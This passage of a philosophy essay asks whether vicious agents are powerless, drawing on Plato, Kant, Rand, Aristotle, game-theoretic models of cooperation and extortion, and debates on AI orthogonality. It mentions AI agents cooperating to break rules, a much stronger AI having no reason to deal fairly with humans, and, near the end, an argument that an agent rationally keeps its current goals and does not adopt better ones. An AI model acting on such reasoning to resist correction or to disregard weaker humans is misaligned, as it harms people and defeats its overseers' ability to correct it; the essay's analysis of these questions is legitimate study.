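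Defenders have two replies. One is that losing justice also weakens a person, because someone who no longer cares what is right will come to reason badly about other things. This may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology, which the privation theory does not itself provide. The other reply is that critics mistake the theory's purpose. Augustine and Aquinas wanted to explain how a good God could have made a world with evil in it, and they were not promising anyone safety from wicked people. That seems fair, and it means that those who now quote the doctrine to show that evil is weak are using it for something Augustine and Aquinas did not intend.

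The doctrine also fits some vicious agents better than others. Many critics, including Russell, have objected that cruelty and hatred are more than a lack of kindness, since a cruel man also wants to see people suffer. An indifferent agent is a better fit, because its fault is only a lack of concern. Bostrom's sand-counting machine may not even be evil by Aquinas's definition, since for a machine built to count sand, lacking concern for people is perhaps no more a defect than lacking the speed of a deer is for a man. The machine could still harm people by digging up the beach they are on.

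### A parasite can kill its host

Rand compares evil people to looters, who need someone to loot. Even if she is right that they can't live any other way, it doesn't follow that they can take only a little. Some wasps, for example, depend completely on caterpillars and still kill them. They lay their eggs inside a caterpillar, and the young wasps eat it from the inside and later lay eggs of their own in other caterpillars.

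The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about people. If nearly everyone lived by preying on others, the producers would die or leave and the predators would starve. That doesn't rule out a few predators doing very well in a large society of producers. For example, one extortionist can make enough from a street of forty shops to retire. Rand partly concedes this when she writes that looters do survive, though "only by their victims".

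Rand's defenders can reply that looters discourage production, take more as there is less to take, and finally ruin themselves along with everyone else. Some looters do ruin themselves, but this may take longer than their victims' lifetimes. The reply also works only if looters who see the end coming want to avoid it. Rand's own villain James Taggart realises, as he watches the torture of Galt, that he wants Galt dead even though his own death will follow. An agent's dependence on its victims need not restrain it if it doesn't care about its own survival.

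People who can't build something may still be able to destroy it. Rearden's wife says that she can't build his mills but can destroy them, and Taggart boasts that he can break whatever track the builders lay. *No Tributes to Caesar* presents such remarks as proof of how empty these people are. They may be empty, but wrecking a steel mill is a large effect, and it takes much less knowledge than building one.

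Support is also hard to take back once someone has given it. In *Atlas Shrugged*, the physicist Robert Stadler lends his science to a government that uses it to build a secret weapon. At the end, a drunken thug who doesn't understand the weapon pulls its levers and destroys everything for miles around, including the country's most important railway bridge. By then, withdrawing Stadler's support would make no difference. Rand probably meant the scene to show what happens when thinkers serve thugs, and it does, but it also shows that a man who creates nothing useful himself can do enormous damage with what other people made.

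### Obedience without agreement

La Boétie tells people that they will be free if they stop serving a tyrant. He would usually be right if they all stopped at once, but each person has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

Suppose a ruler with a thousand subjects can punish only ten of them. If one person refuses to obey, he is certain to suffer for it. If all thousand refuse, each runs a risk of one in a hundred. More generally, if *m* people refuse and the ruler can punish *k* of them, where *m* is at least *k*, each runs a risk of *k*/*m*. Let *b* be what a person gains by not having to obey, and *c* what the punishment would cost him. Refusing is worth it to him only if

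$$b > \frac{k}{m}\,c, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad m > \frac{kc}{b}$$

If the punishment is twenty times as bad as obeying, more than two hundred people have to refuse before refusing makes sense for any of them. Nobody wants to be the first, or even the hundredth, though they would all be better off if they all refused together. The ruler can keep things this way without winning anybody over, by banning meetings, paying informers so that neighbours stop confiding in each other, and giving one group the property of another. Arendt thought that how well terror worked depended almost entirely on how far it had isolated people in this way.

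Calling such obedience "consent" stretches the word. Sharp replies that people who obey out of fear still choose to obey, that some refuse whatever the consequences, and that the ruler's police may refuse too. This is true, and mass refusal has brought down some well-armed regimes. But the police have to weigh the same risks as everyone else, and they are better paid, which gives them more reason to obey.

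A ruler can also force people to think for him, to some extent. Stalin's secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work in a prison design office, where he and other prisoners produced one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War. Rand's followers could say that free engineers would have done better, and they may well be right. That would support the claim that tyranny limits what a ruler can get out of people, but it would not show that he gets nothing.

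Refusal works best against a ruler who wants something from the people refusing, such as their labour or taxes. If he wants their land, and has enough supporters elsewhere, he loses very little when they stop working for him. Arendt thought that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

### An agent that needs nobody

All these arguments about other people's support depend on the vicious agent needing something that it can't provide for itself. Nearly every human tyrant does, because no one can police a country or grow the food for an army alone. But this need comes from human limits, not from vice, and a saint would have it too.

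Rand argues that evil by its nature needs the good, because evil people won't think and so can't produce. But a selfish engineer could grow his own food, make his own tools and let his waste run into the river that his neighbours drink from. He doesn't live off them, and he would lose nothing if they withdrew all their support. A defender of Rand might reply that he is good as far as he thinks and produces, and that he poisoned the river because at some point he stopped thinking. Galt adds that rational people have no conflicts of interest, since each does better by trade than by destruction. But trade is worth the engineer's while only if his neighbours can offer him something he values more than a convenient place to put his waste.

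To show that only living things can have values, Rand herself imagined an agent with no needs, an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She argued that such a robot would have nothing to gain or lose, so nothing could be good or bad for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that real robots can break down, and so can have values. But even if Rand is right about her robot, it could flatten a town without needing producers or anybody's sanction. Arendt made a related exception to her own rule when she wrote that robot soldiers might one day let a single man with a button kill whomever he liked.

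## The view that wrongdoers cannot cooperate

Few wrongdoers can manage alone, and their helpers, as La Boétie noticed of tyrants, are often no better than they are. If everyone in a gang is willing to cheat, each member has to worry that the others will cheat him, and guarding against each other leaves them little time to steal. This is probably the best of the old arguments that evil is impotent. It is about power in the ordinary sense, and much of it can be checked with simple mathematics.

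### Plato's thieves

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translates, Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who thinks injustice is stronger than justice. Thrasymachus isn't much interested in pickpockets. He admires men who can subdue whole cities. Socrates' reply, at 351c to 352d, goes roughly like this:

1. A city, an army or a band of thieves can't accomplish anything together if its members wrong one another.
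2. Injustice produces hatred and factions wherever it appears, so thoroughly unjust people would wrong one another.
3. So a thoroughly unjust group could not act together.
4. Some unjust groups do act together, and enslave cities or rob travellers.
5. So these groups must have some justice in them, which kept their members from wronging one another while they wronged their victims.

Socrates calls such people "half corrupted". Whatever they achieve, they achieve because of the justice they still have, and complete rascals would achieve nothing.

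By this stage Thrasymachus is sulking and agrees to everything. In *Plato's Republic*, an introduction to the dialogue, McAleer (2020) regrets this because he thinks the argument deserved a better opponent. In McAleer's version, whatever makes successful common action possible is stronger than whatever prevents it. Justice makes it possible and injustice prevents it, so justice is stronger. He thinks the argument is sound but proves less than Socrates needs. If justice helps a gang commit more crimes, it seems to be a skill that people can use for good or bad ends, and it is hard to see why such a skill is a moral virtue.

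The second step also fails to distinguish between two kinds of injustice, cheating one's partners and robbing strangers. Only cheating breaks up a gang. Four burglars who always split the takings equally and never inform on one another can rob the same street every winter, because the householders' losses give the burglars no reason to quarrel. John Locke, whom Shorey cites in a note, said that robbers keep rules of justice as "rules of convenience within their own communities", but denied that this showed they had any inborn principle of justice.

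Socrates also moves too quickly from just conduct to justice of character. A thief who pays his partner because the partner has a knife has acted justly on that occasion but has not shown any moral virtue. So the argument shows that gangs need restraint among their members, but fear or self-interest might provide it.

It does, however, rule out running a large enterprise with people who cheat whenever cheating would benefit them that day. To do anything large with others, a vicious agent needs partners who can restrain themselves or some way of restraining them.

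### The divided soul

Socrates then applies the argument to a single person. He says that injustice will set one man against himself, just as it does a city or a family, and so leave him unable to act. This would be a more useful result than the one about gangs, because it would also apply to a villain who works alone.

Socrates extends the argument from groups to individuals by asking whether injustice keeps its power to divide when it arises in one person. Thrasymachus agrees that it does, but he should have objected. Thieves quarrel because one of them takes another's share, but when a man robs a stranger, no part of him has taken anything from another part. A swindler may well be torn between greed and fear of prison, but an honest woman may be just as torn between her duty to her employer and her duty to a sick child.

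Later in the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and says that a person is just when each part does its own job and reason rules. A man whose appetites keep overruling his plans will get less done. But this inner order looks very much like self-control, which is an executive virtue, and a patient poisoner could have plenty of it. Plato says that a man whose soul was in order would never embezzle money or betray his friends. In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs objected that Plato never proves this, and that without that proof the argument shows nothing about justice in the ordinary sense.

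The argument also assumes that the agent, like every human being, has several desires that can conflict. Bostrom's sand-counting machine has only one final goal, so it would have no conflicting desires to reconcile.

### Kant's devils

Immanuel Kant argued both sides of this question in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In an appendix on morality and politics, he writes that moral evil by its nature opposes and destroys its own aims, especially when evil people deal with one another. He turns Plato's point about thieves into a prediction about history by concluding that evil therefore gives way to goodness in the end, though he admits that this happens slowly.

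Earlier in the book, though, in the *First Supplement*, Kant says that the problem of organising a state "can be solved even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". He thinks good organisation is enough to keep a republic going, and is answering people who thought only a nation of angels could do it. He imagines a large number of rational beings who all need general laws in order to survive, but each of whom secretly wants to be exempt from them. The task is to find a constitution under which their selfish intentions hold one another in check, so that in public they behave as if they didn't have them. For example, a devil who wants to evade his taxes still wants the other devils to pay theirs, so he will vote to hire inspectors.

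The two remarks are compatible if evil defeats itself only where nothing restrains it. Intelligent devils would foresee this and set up a state. But then evil's tendency to defeat itself is a practical problem that clever evildoers can solve, and a state of devils would be much more dangerous to its neighbours than a crowd of devils fighting among themselves. Kant says that human wickedness shows most plainly in how states treat one another, because the law hides it within each state.

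One worry is that the inspectors would be devils too, and would take bribes. Kant answers that selfish interests can be set against each other so that nobody has to be trustworthy, though he doesn't explain in any detail how to do this. His solution also requires that every devil need the laws for his own preservation, because a devil who was perfectly safe without them would have no selfish reason to agree to them.

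### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have worked out when selfish agents can cooperate without a state. In the prisoner's dilemma, two thieves have agreed to do a job together, and each can keep the bargain or cheat. If both keep it, they get 3 points each. If both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each thief scores more by cheating whatever the other does, since he gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the bargain and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So two selfish thieves who meet only once will both cheat and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

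Now suppose they expect to do more jobs together, and each of them keeps the bargain until the other cheats, after which he cheats for ever. Let *w* be the weight that a thief puts on the next job compared with this one. It is lower if he is impatient, and also if he thinks there may not be a next job. If he always keeps the bargain, he gets 3 now, 3*w* from the next job, 3*w*² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). If he cheats, he gets 5 now and 1 from every later job. Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

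$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

Cheating gains a thief 2 points once but loses him 2 points on every later job. When *w*, the weight he gives the next job relative to this one, is 0.5, the later losses add up to exactly 2. So thieves who care at least half as much about the next job as about this one can work together for years without any affection or conscience, but not if they expect the police to catch them tomorrow.

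They also mustn't know which job will be the last. If they know it will be the tenth, both will cheat on it, because there is no later job to lose. Since they will cheat on the tenth whatever happens, neither has any reason to behave well on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) explains, mutual cheating is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone) if the players meet once or for a known number of rounds. Cooperation becomes possible when the players don't know how many rounds there will be.

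The threshold of 0.5 assumes a very unforgiving partner. If a thief retaliates only once for each offence, the other can cheat on every second job and make amends in between, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is worse than a steady 3 only if *w* is more than about 0.67. Even a high *w* only makes cooperation possible. If each thief expects the other to cheat every time, neither gains by being the first to trust, so they may keep cheating however patient they are. The mathematics therefore supports Plato's claim that mutual suspicion can ruin a gang. But a long future together makes cooperation possible, and bad people can have that too.

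### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play this game against one another, with the same payoffs. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and each played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for Tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs and in which nobody knew how long a match would last.

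Axelrod thought Tit for Tat won because it was nice, meaning that it never cheated first, and because it retaliated, forgave quickly, didn't try to outdo its opponent and was easy to understand. Tit for Tat has no moral virtue, although people have often taken its success as evidence that good people do well in a selfish world. The version in the second tournament is a few lines of code that return the other player's last move. A thief could follow the same rule with his partners without caring about any of them.

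The tournament also made cooperation easy. Axelrod based the match lengths on a 0.346% chance that the game would end after each move, which corresponds to a weight on the future of about 0.997. Few gangs can expect to last that long. Also, many entrants in the second tournament knew that Tit for Tat had won the first, and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving code for the second tournament working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the time, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. On average the programs cooperated on 75% of their moves. When the researchers added a 1% chance that a move would flip by accident, cooperation fell to 65%, and Tit for Tat did much worse. If two copies of Tit for Tat play each other and one cheats by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates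 for that, and this can go on for a long time. Borufsen's program, which has ways of escaping such cycles of retaliation, came tenth, still above Tit for Tat.

They then added 209 newer programs, for a total of 272. Eleven of the top sixteen had been trained by computer rather than designed by people. These cooperated with other strong programs but not with weak ones, which they seem to have exploited. Knight and colleagues say that these programs' success fits a different set of rules from Axelrod's, starting with "Be a little envious". So the best policy in the most varied field was to cooperate with programs that could retaliate and exploit the rest.

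### Extortion and its limits

For a long time most researchers assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012) proved them wrong in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The strategies they found look only at the last round. Here is one for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner keeps the bargain with a probability of

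- 11/13 if both players kept it last time
- 1/2 if she kept it and he cheated
- 7/26 if she cheated and he kept it
- 0 if both cheated.

In a long enough game, this fixes a relation between her average score, *s*₁, and his, *s*₂, whatever he does:

$$s_1 - 1 = 3\,(s_2 - 1)$$

Each of them would get 1 if both always cheated, and under the formula her gain over 1 is always three times his. If he cheats every time, they get 1 each. If he keeps the bargain every time, he gets about 1.9 and she gets about 3.7. So if he adjusts his play to raise his own score, he will end up keeping every bargain while she breaks more than a third of hers. She also gets more than the 3 she would have got by treating him fairly.

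This looks very bad for Plato, except when two extortioners meet. Each insists on three times the other's gain, which both can have only if both gains are zero. Each therefore gets just the baseline payoff of 1, as Plato's complete rascals would.

This makes extortion hard to sustain in a population where successful strategies spread, because the more extortioners there are, the more often they play one another. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that several studies had already found extortion to be unsuccessful in evolving populations. They identified a related group of "generous" strategies, which forgive opponents who cheat, and found that these came to dominate such populations and were hard to displace. A generous player often scores less than its opponent in a match, but two generous players get 3 each every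 round.

The result depends on who meets whom, though. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion, that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution although it can help cooperation get started. But it finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, as when a host species enslaves the organisms living inside it. The same could be true of landlords who extort from tenants but never have to rent from one another. They avoid the problem Plato saw because they don't extort from each other.

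People don't necessarily resist extortion. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), human subjects played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program scored more than the generous one. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as often with both. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people saw no point in punishing a machine. They also couldn't leave for a better partner, as victims of extortion sometimes can in real life.

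### Gauthier's condition

The thieves considered so far keep their bargains only because they will meet again. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have a reason to be trustworthy even when they won't meet again. Conditional cooperators, whom he calls "constrained maximizers", keep bargains with people they take to be like themselves, even when they could gain by cheating them. "Straightforward maximizers" cheat whenever they would gain by it. Gauthier thinks that people can tell, to some extent, what kind of person they are dealing with, so conditional cooperators will often recognise one another and get chances to cooperate that cheats don't.

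Suppose that people meet in pairs, once each. Someone who exploits a partner gets 1 and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, they get 2/3 each, and if neither does, they get 1/3 each. The result depends on three numbers:

- *r* is the proportion of conditional cooperators in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a conditional cooperator who meets a cheat fails to recognise him, while the cheat does recognise the cooperator, and so exploits him.

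Everyone starts from the 1/3 that they would get without cooperating. A conditional cooperator gains another 1/3 when he meets one of his own kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability *rp*. He loses his 1/3 when a cheat exploits him, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A cheat gains 2/3 when he exploits a cooperator, which happens with probability *rq*. So on average the conditional cooperator does better if

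$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{rp}{3} - \frac{(1-r)q}{3} > \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2rq}{3}$$

Multiplying by 3 and collecting the terms in *q* gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

If half the population are conditional cooperators, *r* is 0.5 and *p* must be more than 3 times *q*. If only a tenth are, *r* is 0.1 and *p* must be more than 11 times *q*. If conditional cooperators recognise each other nine times out of ten, they do better than cheats in the first population as long as cheats exploit them in fewer than 30% of their meetings. In the second population, the limit is about 8%.

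This explains well how dishonesty can hold people back even when nobody punishes it. It also shows how easily the advantage of conditional cooperators can disappear. Even if nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, the chance that two cooperators recognise each other (*p*) has to be about twice the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator (*q*) for cooperators to do better than cheats. If the two chances are equal, cheats do better in every population.

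Plato discusses this kind of cheat in Book II of the *Republic*, where Glaucon says that the perfectly unjust man would have a perfect reputation for justice, because anyone who gets caught is a bungler. Glaucon also tells the story of a Lydian shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Gauthier can reply that nobody has such a ring, and that most people are worse liars than they think. This is probably right, and it means dishonest people will tend to do worse where others know them well. The exceptions will be the best liars, who also have the best chance of becoming very powerful.

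### Honest among themselves

Even someone who passes Gauthier's test may treat outsiders badly. In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson studied an extreme example, the pirates of the early eighteenth century. They were violent men who couldn't go to court when a shipmate robbed them, so on Plato's argument they should have had great trouble working together. Leeson found that they had solved this problem with written constitutions called articles.

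Before a voyage, a pirate crew agreed to articles that set out how they would share the loot and punish anyone who broke the rules. On Bartholomew Roberts's ship, each man had a vote. The captain got two shares and an ordinary sailor got one. A man who lost a limb got compensation from the common fund. Anyone who cheated the company of even a dollar's worth of plate, jewels or money could be marooned. Crews elected their captains and could vote them out. They also elected a quartermaster to look after the food and the loot, so the captain had full command only during a chase or a fight.

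Merchant captains of the time had far more power over their crews and often abused it. Leeson thinks this was because absent owners needed somebody on board to keep the sailors working, while pirates had stolen their ship and so owned it together. The pirates treated one another better than many lawful crews did, and this made them better at robbing people. Roberts's men took hundreds of ships. They did what Kant said intelligent devils could do, without any government above them. Some groups of AI agents have likewise cooperated in breaking rules.

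A defender of Plato could say that the pirates prove his point, since they kept some justice among themselves. But that justice did not protect the people on other ships. If the claim that evil is impotent makes an exception for criminals who are fair to one another, it no longer applies to most of the criminals people fear.

He could also say that robbing outsiders is risky because they fight back. This is true, and Roberts's career more or less ended that way. He died fighting a British warship off the coast of Africa in 1722, and the authorities hanged 52 of his men at Cape Coast Castle. But the castle was a headquarters of the slave trade, which the navy was there to protect. The people who put an end to the pirates were better organised, and kept contracts and paid wages among themselves, but this did not make them any less dangerous to Africans.

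### Creatures too weak to resist

Everyone in these games has some way of hurting the others, if only by refusing to cooperate. Take that away and the reason for cooperating goes too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both thieves got 1 if they fell out. Suppose now that one side is much stronger, and that it gets *F* when there is no agreement, perhaps because it can take what it wants by force. The weight that it needs to put on the future is then

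$$w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-F}$$

| What the stronger side gets without an agreement (*F*) | Weight on the future needed for it to keep one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

If the stronger side gets 3 points without the agreement, it does as well without it as with it. Cheating gains it 2 points now and loses it nothing later, so no amount of patience will make it keep its word. It would have to give future points a weight of 1, and any agent that is even slightly impatient, or slightly unsure that there will be another round, gives them less. This is true however much the weaker side wants the agreement.

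In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines creatures living among us who are rational but so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist us or ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks we would have to treat them gently, out of humanity, but we would not owe them justice, and they could have no property that we were bound to respect. In his view, people have rules of justice because the rules are useful to everyone who keeps them, and we would gain nothing by keeping them with these creatures.

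Glaucon says much the same in the *Republic* when he reports the popular theory that justice is a compromise among people too weak to do wrong and get away with it. He says that anyone who had that power would be mad to agree to the compromise. Gauthier accepted a similar limit on his own theory, saying that animals and unborn children fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

The gentle treatment Hume describes comes from kindness, so a vicious agent, who has none, wouldn't give it. If he also has no need to be fair, his victims have nothing to rely on. Hume adds that Europeans, when they compared themselves with the native peoples of America, were tempted to imagine that they had no need to be fair to them, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

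Gauthier argues that an agreement will last only if neither side got its bargaining position by coercion. In his example, slave-owners want to save the cost of whips and guards, so they offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them willingly. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only out of fear. This gives the masters a good reason not to expect the same service after giving up the whips, but it doesn't give them a reason to free anyone if the whips are cheap and work well.

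Great inequality of this sort is hard to maintain among human beings. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. The strongest man has to sleep and eat food that other people have cooked. Hobbes's point is about human bodies, so it might not hold between people and a much stronger AI.

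## The view that vice damages judgement

A villain strong enough to do without partners still needs good judgement to know which of his plans will work and to notice when one is failing. Aristotle held that vice damages a person's judgement, and several modern writers have made similar claims about societies and machines. If they are right, even a villain who needs no one else is at a disadvantage.

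### Practical wisdom and cleverness

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses practical wisdom, the ability to reason well about how to live and act. He argues in chapters 12 and 13 that nobody can have it without moral virtue. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from an end, which is some view of what is best.
2. Only a good person sees what is really best, because vice distorts people's view of it.
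3. Someone who starts from the wrong end can't reason well about how to live, however good his later steps are.
4. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

For example, a man who thinks the best thing in life is to be richer than his brother may work out a perfect way to cheat his brother of an inheritance. Aristotle would not call him wise, since all his reasoning went into getting something that wasn't worth having.

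Aristotle calls this man's skill cleverness, the ability to find and take the steps that lead to any given end. It is admirable if the end is good and mere villainy if the end is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but a person can be clever without being wise. In chapter 9 Aristotle says that a clever bad man will get what he set out to get, and so has in a way deliberated correctly, though what he gets is a great evil.

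This view supports the impotence claim in Plato's sense of power, because a vicious person lacks an ability he needs to live well. It does little to show that he lacks power in the ordinary sense, which depends on cleverness. Aristotle says in Book VII that a bad man can do ten thousand times as much harm as an animal.

Aristotle also limits the damage that vice does. In Book VI, chapter 5 of the Nicomachean Ethics, he says that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgement about what to do, but not his judgement about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A person whose judgement is ruined in this way is like a driver who has a good map but has chosen the wrong town. He will get there, whereas a bad map might have stopped him, so the good map makes things worse if he plans to burn the town down.

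### Deutsch on criticism

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch makes an argument that seems to escape this limit, because it is about factual knowledge as well as values. As Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) explains, he is a fallibilist, meaning he thinks every attempt to know or achieve anything is subject to error. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and refute the bad ones. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch said that human thought is error correction.

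His argument about wrongdoers goes roughly like this:

1. All ideas start as guesses, and many of them are wrong.
2. People find out which ones are wrong by criticising them.
3. So anyone who protects ideas from criticism keeps mistakes that others would have got rid of.
4. Tyrants and fanatics protect their ideas from criticism.
5. So they create knowledge more slowly than the open societies that oppose them.

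Deutsch calls a society that suppresses new ideas "static". One of his examples is Easter Island, described in Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The broadcaster David Attenborough thought that a magnificent civilisation had failed there because it destroyed its environment. Deutsch prefers Jacob Bronowski's view that the islanders failed because they were unable to change.

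Limiting the damage by suppressing only useless ideas is also hard, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will turn out to be useful. The book's chapter on optimism, online as *The Principle of Optimism*, has a story about a prisoner who must teach the king's horse to talk or be executed. The prisoner might escape, learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk, or think of something that would please the king more. He can't know today what he will think of tomorrow, so he shouldn't plan as if he will think of nothing. By the same reasoning, a king who executes everyone with strange ideas can't know what useful ideas he has lost.

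Deutsch connects this with virtue through another remark of Bronowski's, that scientists have to value truth and be open to change, and that their community has to value tolerance and integrity. This seems right, but a scientist can be scrupulously honest about his measurements and still not care what happens to the people his poison gas is tested on. Honesty helps a group of scientists achieve its aims, whatever they are, just as fairness helps a gang of pirates.

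The fourth step is the weakest. Many vicious people have nothing against criticism. A gang of burglars can discuss frankly what went wrong last time, and a dictator can ban criticism of himself while letting his engineers argue about engines. Such bans probably tend to discourage other criticism too, because an engineer who has seen a colleague arrested for a joke will hesitate to tell a minister that his dam will leak. But a dictator who understands this tendency can take steps against it.

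Creating knowledge more slowly also matters only if there is time for the difference to build up. Suppose that a closed society starts with *h* times the military strength of an open one, and that their strengths grow at yearly rates *g*₁ and *g*₂, with *g*₂ the larger. The open society catches up after about

$$t = \frac{\ln h}{g_2 - g_1}$$

years. If the closed society starts out twice as strong and grows at 3% a year while its rival grows at 5%, this takes about 35 years. The open society needs to survive that long. It also needs to keep its discoveries to itself, because a closed society can copy a design much faster than it could have invented it.

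In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay on artificial general intelligence, Deutsch writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and could do enormous harm by turning to evil. He thinks the same would be true of an artificial mind, and that society should respond by continuing to improve its moral ideas rather than by trying to enslave every intelligence. He hopes that good ideas will win because people can correct them. That is a reason for optimism about a long contest between societies, but we can't infer from it how much damage one creative and vicious agent could do in the meantime.

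### Railton on how children learn

Deutsch's argument is mostly about institutions, while Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and other learning depend on each other within a single mind.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts with infants, who have to work out how objects behave and what people want, mostly by watching. People matter most to a baby because they look after it. By nine months it can tell what someone is trying to do. In their second year, children help strangers who are struggling with a task, without any reward. At three or four they will resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or does too much harm. Railton thinks general learning abilities explain all of this. He cites brain imaging studies in which people making moral judgements rely heavily on a network also used for remembering, imagining the future and working out what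 others think.

Railton also thinks that learning requires trust. A child who refused to trust anyone without proof would never have the experiences that show whom to trust. Two-year-old humans are about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but the children readily work together and share what they get, and he thinks this largely explains why humans go on to learn so much more.

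If moral and other learning depend on each other in this way, a builder might not be able to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton supports this with research finding that psychopaths, contrary to their popular image as cold and brilliant, have serious problems with attention and self-control and are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. As further evidence, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though many of those scientists were Jewish and hardly needed special insight to oppose them.

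The evidence about psychopaths is weaker than it looks. Poor self-control is a lack of executive virtue, and both sides already agree that this makes a villain less effective. The research would have to show that not caring about people causes poor self-control, but the two could have a common cause. Railton also admits that "Machiavellian" people, who take advantage of others, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. He replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. For example, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each kept it for their own advantage. This is a good reason to think a world of Machiavellians would know less, but a single Machiavellian among honest people could still learn from their books.

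An agent can also understand people without caring about them. Railton says an artificial system could do without human feelings if it could model what others want and also give their wants some weight of their own in its decisions. The need to predict people explains why it would learn to model their wants, but not why it would give those wants any weight. A swindler who preys on widows has to know what they hope for and fear, but he gives their hopes no weight. A human child may have to start with real trust and helpfulness because it depends on adults for everything, but an AI that learns from what people have already written doesn't depend on them in this way.

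In a reply to Railton, the psychologist Greene (2017) argues that even very sophisticated learning processes can produce systematically misguided moral intuitions. If so, being good at learning doesn't guarantee that a mind makes good moral judgements, let alone that it acts on them.

### Reconsidering one's goals

A more direct argument is that anyone intelligent enough to be dangerous would be intelligent enough to see that their goals are bad. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this argument against the standard case for fearing a superintelligent AI (one far more intelligent than people). That case relies on the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. They think the case confuses two kinds of intelligence.

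Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal, much like Aristotle's cleverness. General intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to step back from a task. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult who plays chess with a small child may also decide that winning isn't the point. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they think that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that such a machine could also ask whether its goal was good.

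Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that is superhumanly good at the board game Go. People who fear AI readily suppose that it could think, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," or decide to kill all humans to improve its chances. They don't seem to consider that it might think some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could reach the first two conclusions could not also reach this one.

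Dung answers that the program might have the insight but not act on it. His example is a football player whose goal is for his team to win. If the player changed this goal, he might join the other side, and his old team would be less likely to win. So changing the goal is a mistake by the standard of the goal he has now.

To put numbers on this, suppose that his team has a 60% chance of winning if he stays and a 45% chance if he changes sides. Suppose also that the other team will give its prize money to a hospital, and that he understands perfectly well that it would be better if they won. If he cares about hospitals, this gives him a reason to switch. But if all he wants is for his present team to win, he will compare 60% with 45% and stay. In general, an agent that values outcomes by a function *u* has a reason to exchange it for another function *v* only if

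$$E[u \mid \text{it adopts } v] > E[u \mid \text{it keeps } u]$$

where *E* means the average value it expects. Both sides of the formula use *u*, because *u* is all that the agent cares about when it decides. How good *v* is morally makes no difference unless *u* already takes morality into account.

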